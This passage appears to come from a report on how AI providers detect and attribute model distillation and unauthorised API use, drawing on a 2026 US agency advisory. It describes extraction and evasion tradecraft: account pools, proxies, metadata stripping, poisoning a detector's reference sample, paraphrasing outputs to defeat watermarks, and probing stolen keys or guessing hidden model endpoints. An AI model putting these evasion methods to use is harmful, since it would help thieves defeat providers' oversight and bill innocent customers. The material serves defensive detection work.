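A rule that groups accounts can still miss extraction if it sets a minimum number of requests per account. Security Arsenal's *AA26-251a* (2026), a security company's guide to detecting distillation, includes a sample query for API logs. The query groups a day's requests by network address and selects addresses with more than 500 requests or more than five accounts. It then discards any group whose accounts average 100 requests or fewer. The query would therefore discard a group of accounts that each sent 26 requests a day, however large the group. The guide advises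 readers to adjust its request threshold to their own traffic, but any minimum per account gives whoever runs the accounts a reason to open more of them and use each one less.

The query also looks for groups active for at least six hours, but it measures only the time between the first and last request. A person who asked one question at 9 a.m. and another at 5 p.m. would count as active for eight hours. To find continuous use, the provider has to measure the gaps between requests.

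Tokens are often a better measure of extraction than requests. One exchange might be a short question, and another might contain a whole program. Counting only requests gives both the same weight, although the program may give a student model far more to learn from.

### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. In it, the three US agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

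| Company | Period given | What it allegedly sought or improved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agentic functions for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics and reinforcement learning for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation for its models |
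| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agentic functions for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Reasoning, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

According to the agencies, the companies used the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators, which offer models from many developers through one interface. The companies also used grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations" to get round geographic restrictions. Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, software moved the requests to another.

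These are allegations, and some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 appeared. DeepSeek published later versions of V3, which may explain part of the list, but the stated period would still be wrong. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Anyone can run that model on their own machines, and OpenAI's API logs would not record that use.

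The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. Wes argues that the public evidence does not establish how much of any company's final ability came from extracted outputs rather than its own work. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A provider that doubts the "critical core" claim can still use the agencies' description of the techniques, because much of it matches what Anthropic had reported from its own traffic.

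### Techniques inside and outside MITRE ATLAS

The agencies matched much of the activity to the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, which groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists ten tactics from the advisory: resource development, AI model access, execution, privilege escalation, defence evasion, discovery, AI attack staging, collection, exfiltration and impact.

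Some of the matched techniques are specific enough to search for. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, which often switched models and sent thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. It also mentions prompts that draw out hidden reasoning and MiniMax's rapid move to a newly released model.

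The agencies identified four techniques that ATLAS lacked. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* names them, and SecureWorld explains how they work:

- **Premium subscription tier exploitation:** operators spread requests over a pool of premium accounts to avoid usage limits. StepFun allegedly used a pool of employee accounts in this way.
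- **Centralised request routing:** one system controls requests to many models and providers.
- **Automated metadata sanitisation:** software removes identifying details from requests before they reach the provider.
- **Systematic quota and cost optimisation:** software chooses the route for each request according to its price and remaining allowance.

Help Net Security reports that ATLAS does not cover transfer stations, while SecureWorld lists them among the techniques that match ATLAS entries. SecureWorld is more likely to be right, because PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS catalogue, has an entry for proxy services that resell access (AML.T0008.005). A provider can use that number for transfer stations and add its own labels for the four techniques missing from ATLAS.

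The ATLAS term "exfiltration" could mislead readers of an incident report. In its case study of the February campaigns, PromptRiskDB lists the repeated querying of Claude and the training of models on its answers under that term, although no weights left Anthropic. A report that uses the label should state whether the attacker took weights or outputs.

### What to record about each request

A useful API log records the time of each request, the account, the key and the model version. It should also include the network address, the client software, the request settings, the numbers of input and output tokens, and whether the request succeeded, failed or reached a usage limit. The access route should have its own field, since a request through a cloud platform may lack details that a direct request would give the provider. The log should mark any missing details. Otherwise staff cannot tell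 whether a reseller removed them or the provider never collected them.

Account details can stay in a separate table, linked to the requests by an account number. This table should hold the registration time, plan type, email domain, verification result and payment details. The provider does not need to copy card numbers into it and can instead store a keyed hash, which is a code computed from the card number with a secret key. The same card gives the same hash each time, so staff can match accounts that share a card without seeing its number.

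Prompts are harder to compare. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so it would not connect two variations of Anthropic's data-analyst prompt. The provider needs a similarity fingerprint, a short code that stays nearly the same when the text changes slightly. Staff can search these codes for templates and open the full text only when they investigate. Fingerprints still reveal something about the prompts, and they cannot replace the text if investigators later need to know what an operator was trying to extract.

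Providers also have to keep the request log long enough to cover a whole campaign. The Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, so a provider that deleted entries after 30 days would have lost those from the first 15 days by the time it ended. Providers should keep the accounts' registration and payment records at least as long as the request log, because a closed account may share a payment card with one opened months later.

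### Indicators and innocent explanations

In their summary, the agencies tell providers to watch for unusual ratios of subscriptions to usage, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and enterprise-scale traffic. Help Net Security adds round-the-clock use, coordination within pools of accounts, and sudden changes in identifying details. CyberInsider, a security news site, adds accounts shared across several network addresses and coordination across access routes. The table combines these signs with patterns from SecureWorld and the agencies' descriptions of how operators extract reasoning, test answers and switch routes.

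| Indicator | Log fields needed | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock without idle periods | Account, request times | A customer-service chatbot or a team spread over several time zones |
| Unusual ratio of subscriptions to usage | Plan, price, tokens used | A programmer who runs several coding agents |
| New account immediately reaches maximum usage | Registration time, request times, remaining allowance | A company moving an existing product from another provider |
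| Enterprise-scale traffic from a personal plan | Plan, tokens per hour, simultaneous sessions | A start-up that has not upgraded its plan |
| One account on several network addresses | Account, session, address, time | A traveller or someone who switches between office and phone networks |
| Coordinated use by many accounts | Account, request times, prompt fingerprints | A class working on the same assignment |
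| Similar registration or payment details | Registration time, email domain, payment hash | An employer that pays for all its staff with one card |
| Coordination across access routes | Route, request times, prompt fingerprints | A business that uses a second route as a backup |
| Sudden change in identifying details | Client software, address, user and organisation identifiers | A software update or a new office network |
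| Frequent switching between models | Model version, prompt fingerprint, time | A researcher comparing models |
| Thousands to millions of requests on one topic | Prompt text or topic label, cluster | A hospital summarising its records |
| Requests for the reasoning behind a finished answer | Prompt text, classifier result | A teacher preparing worked solutions |
| Repeated tests of answer quality | Prompt fingerprint, answers, time | A customer checking that its product still works |
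| Traffic moves soon after a block or a model release | Route, model, request times, provider's own actions | Customers trying a new model or recovering from an outage |

Every row has an innocent explanation, so a single match is a reason to look further but weak evidence of guilt. Some indicators are especially weak on an API, because APIs are meant to be used by software. Security Arsenal's guide suggests blocking requests from common programming tools, which many paying customers use, though it also lists legitimate server-to-server connections among the likely false alarms.

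One way to calculate the subscription ratio is to compare the price of a plan with what the customer's tokens would cost through the API. A customer who pays 200 dollars a month and uses 300 dollars' worth of tokens may be normal. If 50 accounts with the same payment hash each use 5,000 dollars' worth, staff have both an unusual ratio and a link between the accounts, which are more useful together. However, an employer with 50 busy programmers could produce the same pattern.

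Traffic through resellers causes a different problem because a proxy network mixes the requests of many customers. Its accounts may share payment details while their prompts have nothing in common. Grouping by account would then combine a distillation campaign with hundreds of unrelated users. Staff can search within the group for repeated templates and count those requests separately. They should also keep the original account links, because the reseller may be breaking the provider's rules even if most of its customers are not distilling the model.

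The last indicator requires records that most request logs lack. Staff can recognise a move to another route only if they know when the provider blocked the old one. Similarly, Anthropic could time MiniMax's switch to the new model because it knew when the model was released. Account closures, new limits and model releases should therefore go into the same timeline as the requests, with times accurate to the minute.

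## Telling an extraction campaign from heavy legitimate use

Every indicator of extraction also appears in legitimate traffic, so a provider needs to combine weak indicators and estimate how often the result is wrong. The main methods are statistical tests on batches of queries, classifiers applied to individual prompts, and linking accounts.

### Testing the distribution of queries

A distribution test measures how far a batch of queries, taken together, differs from the provider's normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, built one on a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A language model first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. A function *k* then compares any two queries and gives a score near 1 if they are close and near 0 if they are unrelated.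 For a window of incoming queries and a sample of past normal ones, the software calculates

MMD² = (average *k* within the window) + (average *k* within the sample) − 2 × (average *k* between the two).

Suppose two normal queries score 0.30 on average. An ordinary window then gives 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. Queries in a window full of debugging problems might average 0.60 against each other and 0.25 against the sample, which gives 0.60 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.40.

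The software compares 1,000 pairs of normal batches and sets the alarm threshold at the score that only 5 per cent of them exceed. This requires no examples of attacks. Each new window's score is an average over 20 samples of normal traffic, so it fluctuates less than the score from a single comparison. This probably explains why the false-alarm rate was far below 5 per cent.

The researchers tested the method on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, in windows of 1,500 queries. They also adapted older detectors to the same task, including Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic.

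| Method | Normal windows flagged | Detected when 5% of queries are attacks | Detected at 10% | Detected at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT (2021) | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA (2019) | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

PRADA and SEAT date from when researchers worried mainly about the theft of image classifiers. PRADA checks whether the distances between queries follow the bell curve typical of natural images, and SEAT looks for accounts that send many near-identical pictures. Neither idea transfers well to text. With its original rules, PRADA flagged honest users slightly more often than attackers (51.6 per cent against 49.0 per cent).

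MMD's false-alarm rate would probably be higher in a real service. In each pairing, the normal windows came from the same collection as the reference sample, so the software compared film reviews, for example, with other film reviews. A law firm that had just joined a general-purpose API would also send queries unlike the reference sample. The test measures how much queries differ from that sample, so staff still have to find out why they differ.

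The test also needs a lot of queries. In an experiment on five of the pairings, with attacks making up 10 per cent of the traffic, the detection rate fell from 93.6 per cent to 4.8 per cent when the window shrank from 1,500 queries to 100. An account sending 26 requests a day, the average in the Alibaba campaign, would take 58 days to fill the larger window, but that campaign lasted 45 days. Together, 250 such accounts would fill it in less than six hours, so the test works much better once staff have linked the accounts.

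An attacker who knows about the test can choose queries that resemble normal traffic. When the researchers tried this against a model that classifies film reviews, the detection rate for windows containing 5 per cent attack queries fell from 84 per cent to 70 per cent with the more evasive of two methods. The copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76 per cent to 67 per cent. A patient attacker might do better by getting attack queries into the reference sample. When they made up 5 per cent of that sample, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of normal windows and almost none of the windows containing 5 per cent attack queries. Providers should therefore build the sample from accounts they have good reason to trust and keep old versions of it.

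The most serious weakness is in detecting attacks that use natural queries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark involving two of the same researchers, found that MMD and SEAT recognised an attack that generated its own questions from templates and follow-ups. But they could hardly distinguish normal traffic from the simplest attack, which takes ready-made questions from public collections and trains a student model on the answers. Real operators have an even better source of questions in their own customers. Anthropic reported that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. If customers wrote those requests for their own purposes, a test on their content would detect little.

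### Classifiers on prompts

A classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a request belongs to some category, such as attempts to extract reasoning. Staff train it on labelled examples and choose the probability above which it raises a flag. Running an accurate classifier on every request takes a lot of computing, so Anthropic uses two stages, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A classifier that needs less computing screens every exchange and passes doubtful ones to a more accurate classifier. False alarms at the first stage use extra computing time but do not affect the customer. The production system passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic and refuses 0.05 per cent, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers. Anthropic built it to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, but the design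 could also suit detecting extraction.

Classifiers work best on prompts with an unusual purpose. Few customers ask a model to reconstruct its hidden reasoning word for word, and Anthropic has built detection for such requests. An ordinary programming problem is much harder to classify, because a student model can learn from the answer even when the question looks normal. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences that act on a model's outputs, states that distillation queries and legitimate ones are indistinguishable from the API's side.

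Anthropic and OpenAI have reported large improvements from their newer safeguards, though each company tested its own systems. Anthropic claimed in October 2026 that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, with a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. These results concern protected reasoning, so they are weak evidence about campaigns that collect ordinary answers.

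Staff can detect one form of reasoning extraction without a classifier. OpenAI sends customers the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and their software returns it with the next request. In July 2026, operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it. If a provider logs which account and conversation first received each encrypted block, it can flag any block that comes back from a different account or conversation. A customer who duplicates a conversation might cause the same mismatch, but a block that comes back from an unrelated customer's account is hard to explain as legitimate use.

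### Linking accounts

To link accounts, software treats each one as a point and draws a line between any two that share an attribute. Rare attributes should count for more, so one simple weight is −log₂ of the fraction of accounts that have the attribute. Among 10 million accounts, a payment card shared by 10 has a weight of about 20, while a university network address shared by 10,000 has a weight of about 10. The software adds up the weights between each pair of accounts, deletes the lines with low totals, and treats each group that remains connected as a possible cluster.

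OpenAI's investigation in July shows how linking related prompts can uncover more users. On 24 and 25 July, the company saw 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users, about four each on average. It then searched for related prompts and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

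These figures count the accounts OpenAI linked but don't show how many it linked by mistake. Honest accounts can enter a cluster through a chain of links. For example, account A shares a card with B, and B shares an office network with C, but C may have nothing to do with A. Staff can reduce this risk by requiring two unrelated links before they act, though they will then miss some of the operator's accounts.

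Operators can also break the links between their accounts by buying separate cards, using different proxies and removing identifying details from requests. Some avoid fraudulent accounts altogether by buying logs of genuine customers' conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The provider's records of those conversations would show only genuine customer use.

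### Why most flags can be wrong

Fraudulent accounts are usually a small minority, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent accounts, or 19,200, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,976,000 honest ones, or 99,760. Of the 118,960 flagged accounts, only about 16 per cent are fraudulent.

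In general, if a fraction *p* of accounts is fraudulent, the detector catches a fraction *d* of those, and it flags a fraction *f* of honest accounts, then

share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Honest accounts flagged | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,760 | 19,200 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9,976 | 19,200 | 66% |
| 0.01% | 998 | 19,200 | 95% |

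Catching more fraudulent accounts would help much less than reducing false alarms. If the detector caught every fraudulent account but still flagged 1 per cent of honest ones, only 19 per cent of its flags would be correct.

If Anthropic's claimed rate of less than 0.1 per cent applied to accounts, it would put this invented provider somewhere below the table's middle row. If it applied to requests, a busy customer would risk a false alarm many times a day. Repeated checks also raise the risk in the distribution test. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent per window, an honest customer checked once a week has a 14 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the errors are independent.

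A second check can raise the share of correct flags considerably. If two independent methods each flag 1 per cent of honest accounts, both will flag only 0.01 per cent of them. In practice the errors overlap, because both methods may flag a company that runs hundreds of coding agents. The checks should therefore use different kinds of evidence, such as prompt text and payment records.

Providers act against so many accounts that even small error rates matter. OpenAI takes enforcement action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. If a company acted against 20,000 accounts a week and was right about 95 per cent of them, it would penalise 1,000 honest customers a week.

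The example also assumes a detection rate of 80 per cent, but no provider knows this rate for its own service. Staff can estimate the share of correct flags by investigating a random sample of flagged accounts, but that sample excludes the fraudulent accounts that the detector missed. To estimate the detection rate, staff can run practice campaigns from accounts that the detection team doesn't know about. They should also investigate a random sample of unflagged accounts.

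### Evidence from a suspect model

To support a claim that someone trained a model on its answers, a provider has to examine the suspect model itself.

An output watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider hides in its model's answers. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position in the text, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. Another model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. To test for it, the provider collects text from the suspect model and counts the favoured tokens. An unrelated model should produce about 5,000 favoured tokens in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 is four standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

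Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three methods of this general kind, using 1,000 answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to train a much smaller student model. The watermarks did not reliably survive the training. One method often left no trace in the student, and another sometimes gave a weaker signal for students trained on watermarked text than for those trained on clean text. Real campaigns collect millions of answers, so the benchmark may underestimate how well a watermark survives at that scale.

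An operator can also rewrite the answers before training on them. Only one watermark gave a usable signal in this part of the benchmark. Paraphrasing the answers weakened that signal and lowered the student's accuracy by only two percentage points. Translating them into French and back weakened it more but lowered accuracy by nine points. Both methods made the student's wording much less like the teacher's, though an operator who wants a model that programs well may not care about style.

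A provider without a watermark can compare the suspect model's behaviour with its own. DuFFin, one such method, puts the same diagnostic questions to both models and measures how closely their answers agree. In the benchmark, it ranked copied models above unrelated ones when the copies were made with the template-based attack, but failed to do so for two other attacks. Such a score can support other evidence but is too unreliable to justify an accusation alone.

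Even a clear watermark shows only that the provider's outputs were in the training data, not who collected them. People publish chatbot answers online, so a developer could pick up the pattern by accident in scraped text. A provider could connect the model to particular accounts by using a separate key for each suspected cluster. It would have to record which key it used for which answers and when, since nobody can run the test later without that information.

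### Attribution and the disputed accusations

An accusation of distillation usually combines several claims: that one operator controlled the accounts, that the operator worked for a certain company, and that the company used the answers to train a model. The evidence may be much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had attributed the three campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the laboratory. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and for MiniMax, the timing of the traffic matched the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic did not publish the addresses, the metadata or the names of the partners. An operator who learns which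 detail identified it can remove that detail next time, but without the evidence outsiders cannot check the attribution.

Matching accounts to a company's employees would be good evidence of who used them, but weaker evidence of distillation, because engineers at AI companies also use rival products for their own work. The NSA, CISA and FBI say, for example, that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development. Prompts that repeat one template thousands of times would help to distinguish distillation from engineers' ordinary work.

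The attribution section of the agencies' advisory lists the models that companies allegedly distilled and the skills they wanted, mostly without explaining how the agencies know. The agencies also say that the companies acted "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". SecureWorld points out that this is an inference, with no direct evidence of state direction.

OpenAI was more cautious about who was behind the July campaign. It attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether all the operators it had seen were a single actor. It did not say how many users were in that cluster. Stating the uncertainty separately for each part of the activity is still a good model for an internal record, because later evidence may confirm one part and contradict another.

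Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether the company had distilled OpenAI's models. Chinese officials rejected the September advisory more broadly. An embassy spokesperson called it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models" (ITPro, *What is AI distillation?*). None of these replies addresses the technical evidence, but nobody has published the metadata, so it would be hard to rebut.

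Many independent critics accused the American companies of hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical public reaction and notes that Anthropic had paid 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Distillation without permission is also not limited to Chinese companies. Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. These criticisms are relevant to whether the companies deserve sympathy, but they don't settle whether the companies identified the right operators.

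Another objection concerns privacy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* quotes a social media user as saying that Anthropic seemed to be announcing that it could easily de-anonymise its users. Records that connect a fraudulent account to a researcher could also identify an honest customer, so providers should restrict and log staff searches of those records.

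The quality of the evidence matters because governments may act on it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". The article calls this standard relatively low and says it appears to have been met. A company could face trade restrictions partly because of a provider's logs that it has never seen. The provider should keep those logs in a form that an official or independent expert could check confidentially.

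### Altering responses in secret

The three agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security, a provider can vary its answers, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct conclusions by different routes or make the style inconsistent. It can also send the requests to a less capable model without telling the distiller. A distiller who is unaware of the change may spend weeks collecting inferior training data instead of opening new accounts.

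How much damage this would do is uncertain. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three ways of altering answers to make them worse for training. Antidistillation sampling reduced the performance of students trained by the template-based attack but had little effect on those trained by two other attacks. Rewriting the reasoning had a more consistent but modest effect. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that the apparent success of antidistillation sampling depended on assumptions about how many queries the attacker could send, what other data it had and how it could use the API. They warn that vague assumptions can create a false sense of security.

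Countermeasures may not stay secret either, since the agencies report that the companies use quality evaluations to detect them. An operator could send the same hundred test questions through a suspected account and a fresh one every day and compare the results. If the suspected account's answers got worse, the operator would know that the provider had found it. Correct answers with less detailed reasoning would be harder to spot this way than wrong answers, and would do less harm to a customer the provider had suspected by mistake.

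That harm is the main argument against the practice. In the example with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, almost 100,000 honest customers would receive worse answers without knowing it. A customer whose account is closed can complain, but one who is given a weaker model may blame the product or, worse, rely on its answers. A hospital, for example, might choose a treatment guideline based on a summary that the provider had deliberately made shallower.

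Researchers can be mistaken for distillers because they send large numbers of similar prompts, often to test reasoning. If a provider secretly sends their requests to a weaker model, the researchers may publish results for a model they never tested, and a safety evaluation could miss a dangerous ability. SecureWorld notes that the agencies want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of changes. To do this, a provider has to recognise them, and it may not recognise an independent researcher with an ordinary account.

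When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said that requests flagged for distillation would go to the older Opus 4.8 and that users would be told each time. But a separate safeguard, aimed at frontier language model development, operated silently. The system card described it but the launch announcement did not, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong. After criticism, Anthropic made this safeguard visible too. It warned that visible safeguards might be easier to get around and cause more false positives while it adjusted them, as WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026) reports.

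Visible notices at least let customers report mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, probably because of the biology safeguards. The writer could tell something had gone wrong because Fable showed the change. With a silent safeguard, he would have seen only a weaker model's answer, and Anthropic would have lost a useful report of a false alarm.

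A reasonable compromise is to require stronger evidence for more covert responses. A single flag could lead to a visible usage limit or an identity check, which an honest customer can resolve. The provider would reserve covert changes for clusters with several independent kinds of evidence, require a named person to approve them, and set an expiry date. This would give up some of the advantage the agencies want against operators who are only suspected, but it would affect far fewer honest customers.

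### Logging the provider's own interventions

If a provider changes an answer but logs the request as normal, its records become false. Suppose a chemist complains in June that the model's answers got worse in March. The request log lists the newest model for all her requests, but a detection rule sent 412 of them to an older one. Without a record of this, support staff will tell her that nothing changed, and the provider cannot find the other customers affected by the same rule.

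For each intervention, the log should therefore include:

- the request and account it affected, and the time;
- the rule or classifier version that triggered it, with the score and threshold;
- the model the customer requested and the one that answered;
- the change to the answer, and the original answer if the system produced one;
- the person or policy that approved it, and its expiry date;
- whether the provider informed the customer;
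- the result of any later review or appeal.

The provider should restrict access to these entries, because operators would learn from a leaked list which accounts the provider had identified. Support staff need at least a marker so they know to pass a complaint to the team that can see the full record.

Investigators also need the entries, because an operator who receives poor answers may retry each request three times, and an analyst who does not know about the intervention could mistake the retries for a growing campaign. Staff need them again when they test a suspect model. If that model reproduces an unusual line of reasoning that the provider gave to only one cluster, the match is evidence of copying only if the provider can prove what it sent and to whom.

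## Recording unauthorised use of accounts, keys and supplier access

Unauthorised use of a model doesn't always involve copying it. Someone who obtains another customer's API key can run the model at that customer's expense, and someone who borrows a contractor's login can try a model that the provider has not released. Login checks rarely stop them, because a stolen key works until somebody cancels it. The provider therefore has to compare how each key or login is used with how its owner should be using it.

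### Signs of misuse and who can see them

An API key is a secret string that a customer's software sends with every request. The log should identify each key by a reference number, because anyone who found the full keys in a log could use them. A linked table should list each key's owner, scope (the actions it permits) and model entitlement (the models it can access). Software can combine this table with the request log to find when a key was first used with a model and whether spending on the key has jumped.

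| Route | Events and fields that reveal it | Who holds the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen API key | Requests from a new network; first use of an expensive model; a jump in spending | The provider has the requests, but the customer knows which of its programs should use the key |
| Hijacked cloud account | Login from a new place; new keys or permissions; newly enabled models; changed logging settings | The cloud host and its customer; the model's developer often sees none of it |
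| Misused staff or contractor permission | Use outside the person's task, models or contract dates; refused requests for other models | The provider, while a contractor's employer has the work and device records |
| Supplier environment | Requests for a model the supplier is not working on; more users than it has named staff | The supplier has the individual logins, and the provider may see one shared account |

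Refused requests can also reveal misuse. If a tester who is allowed to use one model requests five others in an evening, and the system refuses each time, either she or someone with her login is looking for models outside her work.

### Stolen keys and hijacked cloud accounts

Criminals find keys in public code, on infected computers and on badly maintained websites. *LLMjacking* (2024), by the cloud security company Sysdig, describes attackers who broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and stole its cloud credentials. They then tried to access Claude models through the victim's cloud account. Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

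The attackers first tested what the credentials could do by asking a model for an answer with an impossible length of −1 tokens. The service returned an error about the number if the account could use the model, and refused access if it could not. This let the attackers check for access without adding to the victim's bill. They also checked whether the account was storing prompts. A provider or cloud host could detect this stage by logging errors and queries about settings, but a spending alarm could not detect it.

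The speed of the alarm also matters. A loss of 46,000 dollars a day is about 1,900 dollars an hour, and a customer who waited for the monthly bill could owe more than a million dollars. *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (Sysdig, 2024) reports more than 85,000 requests by attackers to Amazon's model service. Attackers made 61,000 of these within three hours on one day in July, too quickly for a daily check to stop most of them.

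A careful thief can stay below a spending alarm. If a company normally spends $1,000 a day, an extra $100 looks like ordinary growth. Breaking down spending by the network it comes from makes the theft easier to spot, because the extra $100 comes from a network the company has never used. If the thief resells access through a proxy, hundreds of users may appear in the logs as that one network.

Microsoft sued a group of such sellers in Virginia in December 2024. According to its complaint, the group used keys stolen from customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The group's software, de3u, let buyers create images with OpenAI's DALL-E model without writing code, and a proxy passed their requests to Microsoft's servers. Microsoft noticed the misuse in July 2024 but could not say exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. The theft of the keys may have left traces only in the customers'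 systems.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. It said it had also identified two people in the United States and was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators. After a website is seized, stolen keys still work elsewhere until someone cancels them.

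The provider should keep logging attempts to use a key after cancelling it. The customer's own programs will fail until the customer replaces the key in them. Requests that continue after that probably come from the thief or the thief's buyers, and staff can search other accounts for the addresses that sent them.

### Staff and contractors

Insiders already have keys, so they don't need to steal them. Anthropic warns in the filing for its stock market listing that attackers could get jobs at the company under false identities and that outsiders could pressure employees to share data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In both cases, the login, device and network may look normal.

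As with access to weights, the provider can still compare the use with the approved purpose, so each permission should name one person, their employer, the models they may use, the task and an end date. If a contractor has permission to test a model's French translations until 30 June, staff can question a request for website code in May and any request in July. The end date is especially important for contractors, because their employer may forget to tell the provider when they leave. If access expires automatically, it will still end on that date.

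### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. A dozen launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations received access for defensive work, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

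Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous person familiar with the matter. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) says that this person supplied screenshots and demonstrated the model live.

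Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces more of Bloomberg's account. The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details developers have left exposed. Bloomberg's source worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models and related software for evaluation work. The group used this access and guessed where Mythos was located online from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A breach at Mercor, an AI training company, had revealed that format.

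The source said that the group wanted to play with new models and had run no cybersecurity prompts on Mythos. Its members built simple websites instead, to try to avoid detection. The source also claimed that they could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

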